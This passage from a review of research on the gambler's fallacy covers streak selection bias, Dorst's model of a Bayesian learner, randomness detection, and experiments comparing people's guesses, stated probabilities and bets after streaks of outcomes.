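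Farmer and colleagues had seemed to find the opposite when they asked people to invent sequences. After participants watched real tosses, how often they produced each four-toss pattern correlated at 0.92 with the pattern's chance of appearing at least once in 20 tosses, compared with 0.67 for a measure of complexity. However, that comparison left out the balance of heads and tails, which accounted for much of the result in the later study by Reimers and colleagues. The later study showed people complete strings, whereas the theory concerns outcomes that pass through memory one by one, and Reimers and colleagues accept that people might draw on the true frequencies if they saw the outcomes in sequence. On current evidence, experience may help to explain why unbroken streaks seem rare, but the law of small numbers better explains how people rank all the other patterns.

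### How averages could sustain the fallacy

Miller and Sanjurjo describe another way short records can lead to the fallacy, one that directly concerns predictions about the next toss. Suppose someone sees many short sequences and, in each one, notes the proportion of heads among the tosses that followed a head, or a streak of heads. Because of streak selection bias, these proportions average less than one half. If the person gives every sequence equal weight, more experience will strengthen their mistaken belief that heads is less likely than tails after a head or a streak of heads.

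In Miller and Sanjurjo's model, a sequence that contains M relevant tosses counts as Mᵅ tosses when the person revises their belief. If α is 1, each sequence has its proper weight and the belief settles on the truth. If α is 0, a sequence with one relevant toss counts as much as a sequence with ten. With three-toss sequences and streaks of one head, the belief settles at:

(1 + 1.5 × 2ᵅ) / (4 + 2 × 2ᵅ)

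The four sequences with one relevant toss contribute one success between them. The two sequences with two relevant tosses have success proportions of 1/2 and 1, each weighted by 2ᵅ. The person therefore estimates the chance of another head at 42 per cent if α is 0, 46 per cent if α is a half, and 50 per cent if α is 1.

*How Experience Confirms the Gambler's Fallacy when Sample Size is Neglected* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2018) presents this as an explanation of why the fallacy persists. The explanation is consistent with Kahneman and Tversky's hospital question, where most students ignored the number of births. But it requires people to score each sequence separately and then average the scores. Someone who kept a single running tally across sequences would learn the right answer. The bias also disappears if someone treats heads and tails alike and records only whether each toss differs from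 the one before, because they will see changes half the time on average. It returns if they do this only after streaks of two or more.

The model predicts that the error will be larger when people see shorter sequences, attend to longer streaks or neglect sample size more. The first prediction fits Farmer and colleagues' finding that people who saw the tosses in blocks of five kept their old habits, while people who saw blocks of 100 largely lost them. But the researchers measured the sequences people invented and the ratings they gave, and asked about the next toss only once, at the end. A direct test would show people the same tosses in short or long blocks and then ask for the chance of a tail after a run of heads.

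## The view that a rational learner would also expect reversals

The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks that people can commit the gambler's fallacy without falsely believing in the law of small numbers, and without forgetting how often each pattern has come up, as the observers in Hahn and Warren's theory do. In *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* (2024), he argues that someone who reasons perfectly but doesn't know whether outcomes are independent will usually come to expect streaks to end. This person is a Bayesian learner, an idealised reasoner who assigns probabilities to several hypotheses and revises them by how well each one predicts the data.

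### Switchy, steady and sticky

In Dorst's example, an office worker called Baylee notices each day whether a Prius or a Jeep has taken the front parking space. Each car gets it about half the time. The days are independent, but Baylee doesn't know this and considers three possibilities. The process may be steady, like a fair coin. It may be switchy, so that a car that has had the space several days running becomes less likely to get it again, as with red cards drawn from a pack without replacement. Or it may be sticky, so that a run makes the same car more likely to get it again, as with a player who has a hot hand. All three give each car half the days in the long run, so she can't tell from the overall totals which is true.

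After a streak, a switchy process repeats with probability ½ − c and a sticky one with probability ½ + c, where c grows with the length of the streak. Baylee averages over her hypotheses, and the result simplifies to:

chance of a repeat = ½ − c × (P(switchy) − P(sticky))

A rational learner expects a reversal whenever she thinks a switchy process is more likely than a sticky one, even if she thinks a steady process is by far the most likely of the three.

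In a blog post with the same title, Dorst starts Baylee with probabilities of 25 per cent for switchy, 50 for steady and 25 for sticky. After ten outcomes from a steady process, the average probabilities in his simulations are 20.2, 70.4 and 9.3 per cent, so sticky has lost almost 16 points and switchy about 5. Suppose the last two days both went to the Jeep, and the chance of a switch is now 70 per cent under switchy, 50 under steady and 30 under sticky. Baylee's estimate of the chance of a switch is then 0.202 × 0.7 + 0.704 × 0.5 + 0.093 × 0.3, or about 52 per cent. She has correctly become more confident that the process is steady, but she now leans slightly towards expecting a reversal, which she did not do at the start.

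### Why sticky loses ground faster

In the paper's main simulations, a switchy process switches with probability 58 per cent after a single day. This probability rises by eight points with each further day of the streak, reaching 90 per cent after five. A sticky process repeats with the same probabilities. If Baylee starts from 25, 50 and 25 per cent, the asymmetry begins to appear within three days. The four kinds of sequence in the table are equally likely under a steady process.

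| Three days | Switchy | Steady | Sticky |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same (PPP or JJJ) | 13.9% | 48.8% | 37.3% |
| Repeat, then switch (PPJ or JJP) | 28.4% | 51.3% | 20.2% |
| Switch, then repeat (PJJ or JPP) | 24.7% | 50.6% | 24.7% |
| Two switches (PJP or JPJ) | 33.2% | 49.4% | 17.4% |
| Average | 25.1% | 50.0% | 24.9% |

Half of all learners now lean towards switchy, a quarter towards sticky, and a quarter are undecided. The quarter who saw three of a kind lean most strongly, because the two hypotheses differ most during a streak. A switch starts a new streak of one day, when the hypotheses differ little, so alternation never provides such strong evidence. A commenter on the version of *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* posted to LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, made the same point with four outcomes. In Dorst's model, four of a kind favour sticky over switchy by 7.6 to 1, while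 perfect alternation favours switchy by only 2.6 to 1. But long streaks are rare in steady data, so most learners see sequences without them, which count mildly against sticky.

Another reader objected that steady data provide exactly as much evidence against switchy as against sticky. This is correct on the usual measure, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because on each day the two hypotheses are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions and so lose the same support on average. But a few learners get strong evidence for sticky, while many get weak evidence for switchy. Those few cannot raise the average probability of sticky very far, because no probability can exceed 100 per cent.

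On average, Dorst's learners favour switchy over sticky before they start to predict switches. After three days, learners who saw three of a kind expect a fourth strongly enough to bring the average predicted chance of a switch down to 49.1 per cent. After 50 outcomes, that average has risen to 51.4 per cent, and the learners on average give a probability of 83 per cent to steady, 14 to switchy and 3 to sticky.

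The result also depends on how the hypotheses are defined. If the chance of a switch were always 60 per cent under switchy and always 40 per cent under sticky, the asymmetry would vanish, because exchanging "same as yesterday" for "different from yesterday" would turn one hypothesis into the other, and data from a steady process would support both equally. Dorst agreed in the comments that the departure from one half has to build up over at least two steps. If it built up over a run of alternations instead of repeats, learners would lean towards repeats.

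Dorst's argument therefore depends on streak-based hypotheses being the natural ones. He points to fatigue and depletion as switchy processes and to reputation and momentum as sticky ones, all of which tend to build up as one outcome repeats. He also found similar results when the probabilities depended on all the recent outcomes, as they do in a pack of cards, and when learners were unsure of the long-run rate, the size of the departure or how quickly it built up. The result is fairly general, but it still relies on a judgment about which irregular processes people have in mind.

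### What a limited memory keeps

The error soon becomes tiny for learners with perfect memory. After 150 outcomes, Dorst's learners give steady a probability of about 95 per cent, and after three Priuses in a row they put the chance of a fourth at about 49 per cent. Most adults have seen more than 150 coin tosses, so the theory must explain why the error lasts.

Dorst's reason is that people forget. Suppose Baylee has watched 1,000 outcomes and remembers only the number of Priuses in each of twenty blocks of 50. On average, learners like this put the chance of another Prius at 47.2 per cent after two in a row and 45.8 per cent after three.

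Block totals are a poor guide to whether a process is switchy. In a long block, the total from Dorst's switchy process typically differs from half by about two-thirds as much as a fair coin's total, and the total from his sticky process by more than three times as much as the coin's. A total typical of a fair coin therefore fits the switchy process fairly well and the sticky one badly. Longer blocks don't help much because these ratios hardly change, so the error can persist through any amount of data if the number of remembered totals stays the same.

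Dorst writes that limited memory will produce gambler's reasoning however it is modeled, but the size of the effect depends heavily on what people remember. In 1,000 outcomes, a steady process switches about 500 times, his switchy process about 620 times and his sticky process about 220 times. Someone who remembered only the number of switches from a steady process would be almost certain that it was steady, and would barely lean towards expecting either a switch or a repeat. So the explanation works only if people remember roughly how often heads came up and forget how often the outcome changed. Dorst cites evidence that people are good at learning proportions, which supports the first of these conditions.

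The same learners behave like people in other ways. If they remember seven block totals, they put the chance of a repeat at 47.5 per cent after one outcome and 44.5 per cent after three in a row, but at 57.1 per cent after eight, because a streak that long is itself evidence that the process is sticky. Rabin and Vayanos's model also shifts from expecting reversal to expecting continuation, but it assumes from the start that people wrongly believe luck reverses, an assumption Dorst's model does not make.

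Dorst's learners can also invent sequences by imagining 20 possible next outcomes and writing down the more common one. With ten remembered totals, they repeat an outcome 43.7 per cent of the time after one occurrence, 37.4 per cent after two in a row and 32.5 per cent after three, compared with 46, 38 and 30 per cent for Rapoport and Budescu's participants. If the learners imagine only one outcome each time, the figures are 48.8, 46.7 and 44.5 per cent, much too close to one half to match the participants'. Dorst uses different numbers of remembered totals for different findings and did not fit his model to the data or compare its fit with that of rival models, so the agreement is about as weak a test as the agreement with Rabin's ten-ball urn.

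### Whether independence is obvious

Dorst argues that even the standard examples of randomness are less clear than they seem, in reply to the objection that Baylee is right to wonder about parking spaces but nobody should wonder about coins. Slot machines can change their payout probabilities, and roulette wheels have had slight biases. Many everyday processes also depend on the past. Cards run out, a speaker who has just answered a question is less likely to be called on again, and a runner in the lead gets tired.

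A coin toss also depends on the past, because the side that starts on top affects how the coin lands. In 2007 the mathematicians Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery worked out that a coin tossed by thumb usually wobbles as it spins. The wobble keeps the starting side facing up for slightly more of the flight, so the coin should land on that side about 51 per cent of the time.

Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) tested this with 350,757 tosses in *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*. Forty-eight people tossed 44 kinds of coin, caught them in the hand and filmed themselves, some in sessions of up to twelve hours. The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8 per cent of the time. Heads came up 50.0 per cent of the time, so the coins were fair. Someone who bet a dollar at even odds on the starting side in each of 1,000 tosses would end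 up about 15 dollars ahead on average.

The tossers varied, with one getting the same side 60.1 per cent of the time and another 48.7 per cent. Without the four people with the highest rates, each of whom made fewer than 4,000 tosses, the overall figure falls to 50.6 per cent. The bias also faded with practice, from an estimated 51.5 per cent at the start to almost nothing after about 10,000 tosses, perhaps because people learned to toss without a wobble. The tossers knew the hypothesis, so some could have influenced the results, but Bartoš and colleagues think this unlikely because of the nature of coin tossing, the video recordings and the close match with the physical prediction. In an informal replication by another researcher, 820 people made ten tosses each and got the same side 50.9 per cent of the time.

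The same-side bias supports Dorst's claim that independence isn't self-evident, but it doesn't support the gambler's expectation of reversals. In the study, each toss started with the coin the same way up as it had just landed, so the bias made streaks slightly more common than they would be by chance. A tosser who turned the coin over before each toss would make streaks slightly rarer. Someone who doesn't know the tosser's habits has no reason to expect either more streaks or fewer.

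### How little random data can prove

Even a careful observer will find it hard to confirm that a process is random. Williams and Griffiths (2013), in *Why Are People Bad at Detecting Randomness?*, attribute much of the difficulty to the mathematics of the problem. A fair coin is one special case among all possible coins, so any result that is likely from a fair coin is also likely from a slightly biased one.

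Suppose that a coin is either fair or has an unknown bias, with every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. A particular order of ten tosses with five heads has probability 1/1,024 if the coin is fair and 1/2,772 if it isn't. This favours fairness by 2.7 to 1, the most that any ten tosses can favour it. Ten heads in a row favour bias by 93 to 1. The same arithmetic applies to repeats and switches. Someone who gives independence a 50 per cent chance, and then sees five repeats and five switches, should still put the chance of some dependence at 27 per cent.

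In Williams and Griffiths's first experiment, 120 undergraduates judged the source of 50 sequences of 40 tosses. One group had to tell fair coins from biased ones. A second group did much better at telling coins that land heads 30 per cent of the time from coins that do so 70 per cent of the time. A third group had the same task as the second, but with sequences chosen to give only as much evidence as the first group had, and it did no better than the first. Weak evidence was therefore enough to explain the errors in this task, without any mistaken idea of randomness. In another experiment, where people judged whether tosses were independent or tended to repeat or alternate, both weak evidence and the known preference for alternation contributed to the errors.

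Inference about the source of a sequence may also explain why some sequences look random and others don't. Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues, in *Subjective randomness as statistical inference*, define the randomness of a sequence x as:

log P(x | random) − log P(x | regular)

Griffiths and colleagues define the randomness of a sequence as the evidence that it came from a random source rather than a regular one. A fair coin produces HHHHHHHH and HTHTTHTT with the same probability, 1/256. If the regular source is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, it produces the eight heads with probability 1/9 and the mixed sequence with probability 1/504. The regular source is therefore about 28 times as likely as the random one to produce the eight heads, but only about half as likely to produce the mixed sequence. They also consider richer kinds of regularity, such as symmetry and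 anything else that a short computer program could produce. This connects their definition to Falk and Konold's idea that random-looking sequences are hard to encode.

On this account, people who call HHHHHHHH less likely than HTHTTHTT are giving a sensible answer to a question about what produced the sequence. But the account doesn't explain the gambler's fallacy, because someone who takes eight heads as a sign of a biased coin should expect a ninth. Weak evidence explains how doubt about independence can last, and Dorst's asymmetry would turn that doubt into an expectation of reversal.

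### Whether the learner has made a mistake

Several readers on LessWrong thought Dorst had the wrong title, because a Bayesian who starts with reasonable beliefs cannot commit a fallacy. Suppose someone really does choose a process at random each time, with a 25 per cent chance that it is switchy, 50 per cent that it is steady and 25 per cent that it is sticky. If Baylee starts with those probabilities, a switch will follow on 52 per cent of the occasions when she gives it a 52 per cent chance. Nobody with the same information could do better. Her forecasts look biased only because Dorst scores them on steady processes alone.

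The objection is correct, but it does little damage to Dorst's argument, since he too thinks that Baylee reasons well. A learner whose starting probabilities match the world needs no defence, and one whose probabilities don't match it will make errors that more data should correct. The case for calling gamblers rational therefore depends on whether people have good reason to take switchy processes seriously. One reader gave the example of a video game in which an enemy has two attacks and the player cannot tell whether the program picks them at random. Doubt is reasonable in that case, but the same reader thought it ridiculous to assign a probability of one third to a coin being switchy.

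Some readers also said that "fallacy" properly applies only to someone who knows that the outcomes are independent and still expects a switch. Dorst replies that knowing outcomes are independent means knowing that a switch is no more likely after a streak, so anyone who expects a switch lacks that knowledge or fails to use it. He says there is little evidence that people commit the fallacy in this narrow sense, and that merely expecting a switch, the broader sense of the term, need not be a fallacy.

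A reader objected that this would rule out errors of reasoning, since people who know how to spell a word still mistype it. The criticism is fair, because failing to use what one knows is an ordinary mistake, and Dorst's own wording allows for it. Most of Farmer and colleagues' participants who would bet on tails after five heads also said that the two sides were equally likely, so they seem to have known the odds but not used them when betting. Economists have tried to describe the expectation of reversals without judging it. Noor and Payró (2026), in *A Subjective Theory of Belief in the Gambler's Fallacy*, define a belief in reversion to the mean without assuming an objectively independent process, so holding the belief is not automatically an error.

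A fair coin is the hardest case for Dorst's model. Someone who is 98 per cent sure that a coin is steady, and thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that it is switchy, should put the chance of a fourth head after three heads at 49.5 per cent. Rapoport and Budescu's participants repeated an outcome only 30 per cent of the time after three or more in a row. To reach that figure, the probability of switchy would have to exceed that of sticky by 83 percentage points. Few people can believe that about a coin, so the model can match such figures only if people make a firm choice when they only slightly favour one outcome, as the learners who imagine 20 outcomes do.

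Rao and Hastie (2020) also showed people sequences from a mechanical device, a person pursuing a goal or a financial market. Their preprint reports that people expected streaks to reverse only when the source was a mechanical bingo cage with a fixed, known rate of one half. They called this expectation irrational because they had told participants how the device worked. Dorst can partly explain the pattern. His learners become surer that a process is steady as they gain experience, but their remaining doubt increasingly favors its being switchy, so they should expect reversals from a familiar device. But this explanation requires that participants doubted what the experimenters told them.

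Even slight doubt that an outcome will repeat can lead a large majority of people to bet against it. In one of Dorst's simulations, learners who had just seen one outcome put the chance of a repeat at 47.4 per cent on average, but only 31.3 per cent thought a repeat was more likely. If real people are like this, most should guess "tails" after heads while their stated probabilities stay close to one half. *On the Robustness and Provenance of the Gambler's Fallacy* (Xiang, Dorst and Gershman, 2025) tested for this difference between guesses and stated probabilities, and *Replication Report* (van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the results.

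## Do people believe the odds have changed, or only guess as if they had?

After four heads, a guess of "tails" is as likely to be right as a guess of "heads", so choosing tails is weak evidence of what the guesser believes. One person may think that tails has become more likely. Another may think the two sides are equally likely and pick tails because it feels like the more natural way for the sequence to continue. Both make the same point prediction, which is a guess that names one outcome. To distinguish them, we need a probability judgment, which is a stated chance such as "60 per cent heads".

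A bet with unequal payoffs can also separate belief from mere guessing. Suppose a correct bet on heads pays 55 points and a correct bet on tails pays 45. Tails is the better bet only if its chance is above 55 per cent, so someone who chooses it either has a false belief or doesn't care much about the points.

The three explanations of the gambler's fallacy all imply that people misjudge the odds, but by different amounts. After three heads, people would put the chance of a fourth at 29 per cent under Rabin's ten-ball urn model, and at 39 per cent by a rough calculation based on Hahn and Warren's theory. Dorst's learners stay much closer to one half, though their guesses lean further from it than the chances they state. If people think the chance is still 50 per cent after a streak of heads and guess tails anyway, all three accounts explain a belief that people don't hold.

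### One bingo cage, two kinds of answer

Rao and Hastie ran matched experiments that differed only in how people answered. In one pair, the outcomes came from a mechanical bingo cage with 50 red and 50 blue balls. The machine put each ball back before drawing the next, and participants had to answer questions about the procedure correctly before they could start. They then watched sequences of eight draws. In the first experiment, 56 people rated the chance that the final streak would continue on the ninth draw, from 0 to 100 per cent. In the second, 101 people predicted the ninth draw by choosing a colour.

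The average rating was below 50 per cent for every streak from two to seven balls long, and it did not consistently rise or fall as streaks got longer. Among the people who chose a colour, only 20 to 30 per cent predicted a repeat. To compare the two groups, Rao and Hastie counted any rating above 50 per cent as a prediction of a repeat and any rating below it as a prediction of a reversal. By this measure, the share predicting a repeat was 11 percentage points lower in the group that had to choose a colour.

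They found a gap in the same direction in all nine such comparisons, which also covered share prices and investment analysts. It ranged from 11 to 37 points. In one of the nine, the gap appeared even though one prediction was better than the other. The machine first picked one of three cages at random, with 25, 50 or 75 red balls in every hundred, and then drew all eight balls from it. A streak of reds was therefore evidence that it had picked the cage with the most reds. After one blue and seven reds, the chance of another red was about 72 per cent, so predicting blue was a mistake. Yet the share predicting red was 26 points lower among people who had to choose than among those who gave ratings. But everyone received 2.50 dollars regardless of how well they predicted, so the mistake didn't reduce their pay.

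Rao and Hastie suspect that a choice between two colours invites an intuitive answer, while a numerical scale reminds people of the 50 per cent they have just read about. If they are right, some people who answer "50 per cent" are repeating the instructions, and asking people to state the chances makes the fallacy look weaker than it is.

### Sequences that are really random

In *On the Robustness and Provenance of the Gambler’s Fallacy*, Xiang, Dorst and Gershman argued that nobody had properly tested whether people believe the odds have changed. Most experiments had collected only guesses. The few that collected probability estimates had used sequences that were not independent, so expecting a reversal was not clearly an error.

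Rao and Hastie's sequences are open to this objection. Each participant saw eighteen, of which six ended in streaks of two to seven balls and twelve ended just after a change of colour. A random process would produce an average of nine that ended just after a change. Three ended in a streak of five or more, compared with an average of about one for a random process. Someone who noticed how often the colour had just changed had at least some reason to expect another change.

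Xiang and colleagues therefore generated independent sequences. They ran five preregistered experiments, each with 150 American adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw 18 sequences of coloured balls. Participants showed a significant gambler's fallacy when they guessed the next colour, but Xiang and colleagues found none when participants stated the chance of each colour.

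A further experiment repeated an earlier study with sequences that were not independent. Like the earlier study, it found a gambler's fallacy in the chances people stated, but the effect was small, and Xiang and colleagues traced it to a small proportion of the participants.

Xiang and colleagues also checked whether people could have reached their guesses by imagining draws based on the chances they stated. Someone who puts the chance of another red at 45 per cent might imagine one draw and report its colour, and so guess red 45 per cent of the time. If they imagined twenty draws and reported the more common colour, they would guess red about 33 per cent of the time. But someone who puts the chance at exactly 50 per cent would guess red half the time, however many draws they imagined. The researchers could not reconstruct people's guesses this way. They concluded that the fallacy arises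 when people decide on an answer, and that explaining it may take new theories.

This result is awkward for Dorst's account, because his learners invent sequences by this kind of sampling. The lack of a lean in the chances people stated is less of a problem for him, because experienced learners in his model lean by only about one point, which is hard to detect.

### Two replies based on the same data

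Van den Berg and colleagues rechecked the study for the Institute for Replication. The team, which included Joshua Miller, co-discoverer of streak selection bias, reran the original code on the processed data and reproduced all the main results. Without the raw data, they couldn't test whether the results depended on people who answered too fast or failed attention checks.

Van den Berg and colleagues then ran two analyses of their own. The first tested the simplest form of the fallacy, using only the colour of the last ball. People thought that colour less likely to come next, both in their guesses and in their stated chances. The second used the length of the final streak. The longer the streak, the more people expected a reversal, again in both kinds of answer. The researchers call this strong evidence of a gambler's fallacy in probability judgments.

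The same set of answers may support both conclusions partly because random sequences contain few long streaks. Only a quarter of them end in a streak of three or more, and only one in sixteen ends in a streak of five or more. An analysis that concentrates on long streaks therefore has few answers to use, while one based on the last ball can use them all.

A separate preprint, *A Gambler’s Fallacy for Probability Judgments when Event Sequences Are Truly Random*, also reports strong evidence of the fallacy in the stated chances, using the original methods and very similar ones. An earlier version reports that not every participant showed it. The preprint criticises Xiang and colleagues for calling for new theories without directly testing the old ones. It fits two existing kinds of model to the data, a version of Rabin and Vayanos's model and an improved version of a representativeness model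 that Xiang and colleagues had used. Both account reasonably well for guesses and stated chances.

The preprint also proposes stratified random sampling as a better way to choose sequences. An experimenter could, for example, sort all possible sequences by the length of the final streak and draw at random from each group in its true proportion. Each participant would see a representative set, rather than one that happens to have too many long streaks or none.

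Both replies conclude that these participants expected reversals when they stated chances, which undercuts the original study's main claim. They disagree about how much guesses differ from stated chances. Van den Berg and colleagues confirm that the two are fundamentally different, while the preprint argues that Xiang and colleagues overstated the difference. The lean toward reversals may be small even though the evidence for it is strong, because 150 people gave 18 answers each, and 2,700 answers are enough to show a lean of a point or two clearly.

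### How far stated chances move

Benjamin and colleagues measured the size of the lean with questions that left little doubt that the coin was fair. A computer had simulated a million sets of ten fair tosses. Participants read that some sets began with, say, five heads, and estimated the percentage of these that also had a head on the next toss. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of a cash prize. In the second of two experiments, 308 students at Berkeley answered for streaks of one to nine heads. They also estimated the chance of a head at a random place in a set, given heads at one, two or five other random places. The table compares the students' average answers with how often Rapoport and Budescu's participants repeated an outcome when they made up sequences.

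| Heads already seen | Stated chance of a head after a streak | Stated chance of a head, earlier heads at random places | Repeats in invented sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| 2 | 41% | 41% | 38% |
| 5 | 38% | 37% | 30% (three or more) |
| 9 | 35% | not asked | 30% (three or more) |

For the first toss of a set, the students' average answer was 50 per cent, so the decline in the second column is a response to the heads. The decline is slower than in the invented sequences. After nine heads, the students gave heads a better chance than people give it after three when they make up a sequence. Benjamin and colleagues' estimates of α, the strength of the expected reversal in Rabin and Vayanos's model, ranged from 0.02 to 0.16, and some could not be distinguished from zero. Rabin and Vayanos had estimated about 0.2 from the invented sequences, so part of that figure probably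 reflects the difficulty of inventing them.

The averages do not show how divided the students were. The median answer was 50 per cent after every streak, and 44 per cent of the students gave 50 per cent every time. The overall average fell to 35 per cent after nine heads, so the other students must have averaged about 23 per cent at that point. All of these other students answered below 50 per cent at least once, and two-thirds of them never answered above it. The first experiment, with 104 customers of a food court in Pittsburgh, had a similar pattern, but about a third of them answered 10 per cent at some point and seem to have misunderstood the question. Among the other 69, the average fell from 48 per cent after one head to 37 per cent after nine.

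The estimates for random places are the hardest to defend. Benjamin and colleagues asked the same questions about sets of a million tosses, and after five heads at random places, people put the chance of a head at another place at about 40 per cent on average. Even someone who believes that every such set contains exactly 500,000 heads should lower the estimate only to 49.9998 per cent, and someone who suspects that the coin is loaded should raise it above one half. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that no consistent set of beliefs about the tosses could produce these answers.

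The students' answers about sets of ten tosses were also inconsistent. If a tail is nearly twice as likely as a head after nine heads, then sets with nine heads should be nearly 20 times as common as sets with ten heads, because the single tail can fall in any of ten places. But when the students estimated how often each total occurs, their answers implied a ratio of about 10, which is correct. Bayesian learners who merely doubted that the tosses were independent would have consistent beliefs, even if odd ones. This is evidence that the students did not reason that way.

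The students' answers also show how a modest lean can produce very lopsided guesses. About 44 per cent of them always said 50 per cent, 37 per cent sometimes went below 50 per cent but never above it, and 19 per cent gave a mixture. Suppose people like this had to guess the next outcome and always chose the side they thought more likely. If the first group guessed evenly, the second always guessed a reversal and the third split evenly, about 31 per cent of the guesses would be for a repeat. That is just above the 20 to 30 per cent that Rao and Hastie found with the bingo cage, and it requires no extra error when people choose an answer. Sampling produces such lopsided guesses less easily, because it keeps people's guesses closer to their stated chances.

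Some people seem to err only when they choose. Xiang and colleagues' conclusion fits the participants in Farmer and colleagues' experiment who would bet on tails while saying that the two sides were equally likely. But the Berkeley students who put the chance of a head well below one half held a false belief before they had any choice to make.

### Bets with unequal payoffs

Benjamin and colleagues also had participants bet on tosses. In the second experiment, each student saw the first few tosses of a set and bet on the next one. A correct bet earned tickets towards a prize. The payoffs varied at random, from 55 tickets for heads and 45 for tails to the reverse, and the two sides never paid the same. Betting on a reversal therefore paid less about half the time and more the other half. Someone who knew the coin was fair would take the side that paid more.

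Students considered both the payoffs and the earlier tosses when betting. For each toss by which tails outnumbered heads, they were 3.0 percentage points more likely to bet on heads. At that rate, they would be about 15 points less likely to bet on heads after five heads in a row than after an even split. The comparable figure in the first experiment was 1.0 point, too small to distinguish from chance.

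The bets were roughly as biased as the stated chances. Benjamin and colleagues simulated bettors who held the students' stated beliefs about streaks and bet as erratically as the real ones. The simulated bettors moved by 3.6 points for each extra tail, and the data are consistent with no difference between that figure and the real bettors' figure. In this experiment, at least, people who expected a reversal were willing to lose something by betting on it.

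Students who chose the side that offered 45 tickets over the side that offered 55 gave up five tickets on average. Each ticket added 0.05 percentage points to the chance of a prize, so the mistake lowered that chance by a quarter of a percentage point. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that their incentives were weak, and the bets were noisy enough that the students often chose a side that neither the payoffs nor the fallacy favored.

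The amount that people stake is an even less direct measure of belief. In the experiments in *'Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!'*, people predicting red or black at roulette showed the gambler's fallacy in their choices of colour. After a run of losses, however, their bets and their confidence ratings did not change in the same way. A large bet may come from a wish to win back money as well as from a belief about the next spin.

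### When the same people bet and estimate

In Rao and Hastie's experiments, one group guessed outcomes and another stated the chances, so the groups might have differed in other ways. Bradley (2024), in *Factors Affecting Perceptions of Random Events*, had 201 online participants do both. They learned that a computer had simulated a million sequences of 15 tosses of a fair coin, saw the first 14 tosses of one sequence at a time, and answered a question about the fifteenth. For half of the 60 questions, they placed a bet with unequal payoffs like Benjamin and colleagues'. For the other half, they estimated how often the toss would be heads, earning more for closer estimates.

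The participants' bets followed the gambler's fallacy, as though heads made another head less likely, but their estimates leaned towards the hot hand, as though heads made another head more likely. Whether they saw the earlier tosses as a string of letters or as a line on a graph made no significant difference. Only 18 of the 201 participants gave the best possible answer to every question.

This goes further than Xiang and colleagues' result, because the stated chances moved in the opposite direction. Bradley thinks that people accept that the coin is fair when they bet but treat its bias as unknown when they estimate, so they infer it from the earlier tosses. That would be strange after reading that the coin is fair, and a simpler possibility is that some participants reported the share of heads they could see. Someone who sees nine heads in fourteen tosses and answers "64 per cent" may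 have misread the question, but the answer would look the same as a belief in the hot hand. Participants also had little financial reason to read more carefully, since an estimate that was ten points worse cost them a third of a cent.

Participants spent nearly twice as long on the estimates as on the bets. This fits Rao and Hastie's idea that a numerical scale makes people think harder, although in Bradley's experiment the extra time led to a different error instead of the right answer.

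The studies also differ in how many outcomes people saw before they answered, which makes their results harder to compare. Rao and Hastie showed eight and Bradley fourteen, while Benjamin and colleagues' bettors saw between zero and nine. Wang and Li (2025), in *The number of available sample observations modulates gambler’s fallacy in betting behaviors*, report that the number of past outcomes shown affects how strongly bettors commit the fallacy. Participants can use fourteen mixed tosses to estimate a coin's bias, but they mostly just react to a short unbroken streak. Some of the disagreement over what people believe may therefore come from differences in what the experimenters showed them.

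## When people expect a streak to end and when they expect it to go on

Bradley's participants bet as if a run of heads would end but gave estimates as if it would go on. After equally long streaks outside the laboratory, many people expect a roulette wheel to change colour but a basketball player to score again. Rabin and Vayanos derived both expectations from a single belief about luck, but something must still determine which one a person holds. Experimenters have studied whether the expectation depends on the source of the outcomes, the length of the streak, and the person's own luck and sense of control.

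### Colours that reverse and guesses that continue

In 2004 the psychologists Peter Ayton and Ilan Fischer found that the same people could expect one kind of streak to end and another to go on. Thirty-two students at City University in London played 200 rounds on a computer wheel that was half red and half blue. In each round they guessed the colour and rated their confidence, then won 5 pence if they were right or lost 5 pence if they were wrong. The longer a colour had been coming up, the less likely the students were to guess it again. But the more guesses in a row they had got right, the more confident they felt about the next one, and a run of wrong guesses lowered their confidence.

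The colours and the results of the guesses were the same kind of sequence, because each colour had a chance of one half on every spin and so each guess had the same chance of being right. Ayton and Fischer argued that the law of small numbers alone cannot explain why a run of reds should suggest blue while a run of good guesses suggests another good guess. They proposed that people expect reversals from inanimate processes because they have seen supplies run out, and expect streaks from people because they have seen skilled performance go up and down.

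One weakness of the comparison is that the students chose colours but rated confidence, and the way people answer affects what they seem to believe. A second experiment used one kind of answer throughout. Thirty-three students in Israel judged what had produced each of a set of disguised sequences of 21 symbols, for example a basketball player or a coin. They tended to attribute sequences with few alternations to the player and those with many to the coin.

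Whether people attribute streaks to human performance depends on the alternative they are offered. The Psychonomic Society's *Waking sleeping numbers with your hot hand* describes later experiments by Fischer and Savranevski. When participants chose between human performance and chance, they again attributed streaky sequences to humans. When they chose between human performance and "some other process", they were more likely to attribute sequences that alternated a lot to humans. They associated chance with frequent alternation in every comparison. So people's expectations seem fairly fixed for chance and much vaguer for human performance.

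*Opioidergic and dopaminergic manipulation of gambling tendencies*, a drug study of male recreational gamblers, measured both expectations in one roulette task. The gamblers chose a colour 51 per cent of the time after a short run of that colour and 43 per cent after a longer run. They were slightly more confident after right guesses than after wrong ones, but the difference was not quite significant.

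A gambler who sees a run of one colour has often made a run of wrong guesses too. Mossbridge, Roney and Suzuki (2017), in *Losses and External Outcomes Interact to Produce the Gambler’s Fallacy*, tried to separate the effects of the two. They showed people a series of dice rolls and asked whether the next total would be odd or even. They arranged for one series to include four even totals in a row and another to include four odd ones. Among participants who had guessed wrong at least twice in a row by then, 32 of 36 predicted a change after the even run and 37 of 41 after the odd run. Among those with no run of right or wrong guesses, 12 of 25 and 15 of 25 did, about what coin-flipping would give.

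Mossbridge and colleagues' conclusion that the gambler's fallacy needs both a run of outcomes and a run of failures is too strong. Failure can't be necessary, because Benjamin and colleagues' students expected reversals in tosses they had never tried to guess. The losers in Mossbridge and colleagues' study had also been betting against the run before the guess that counted, since only someone who keeps guessing "odd" can keep losing during a run of even totals.

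### What people think is producing the streak

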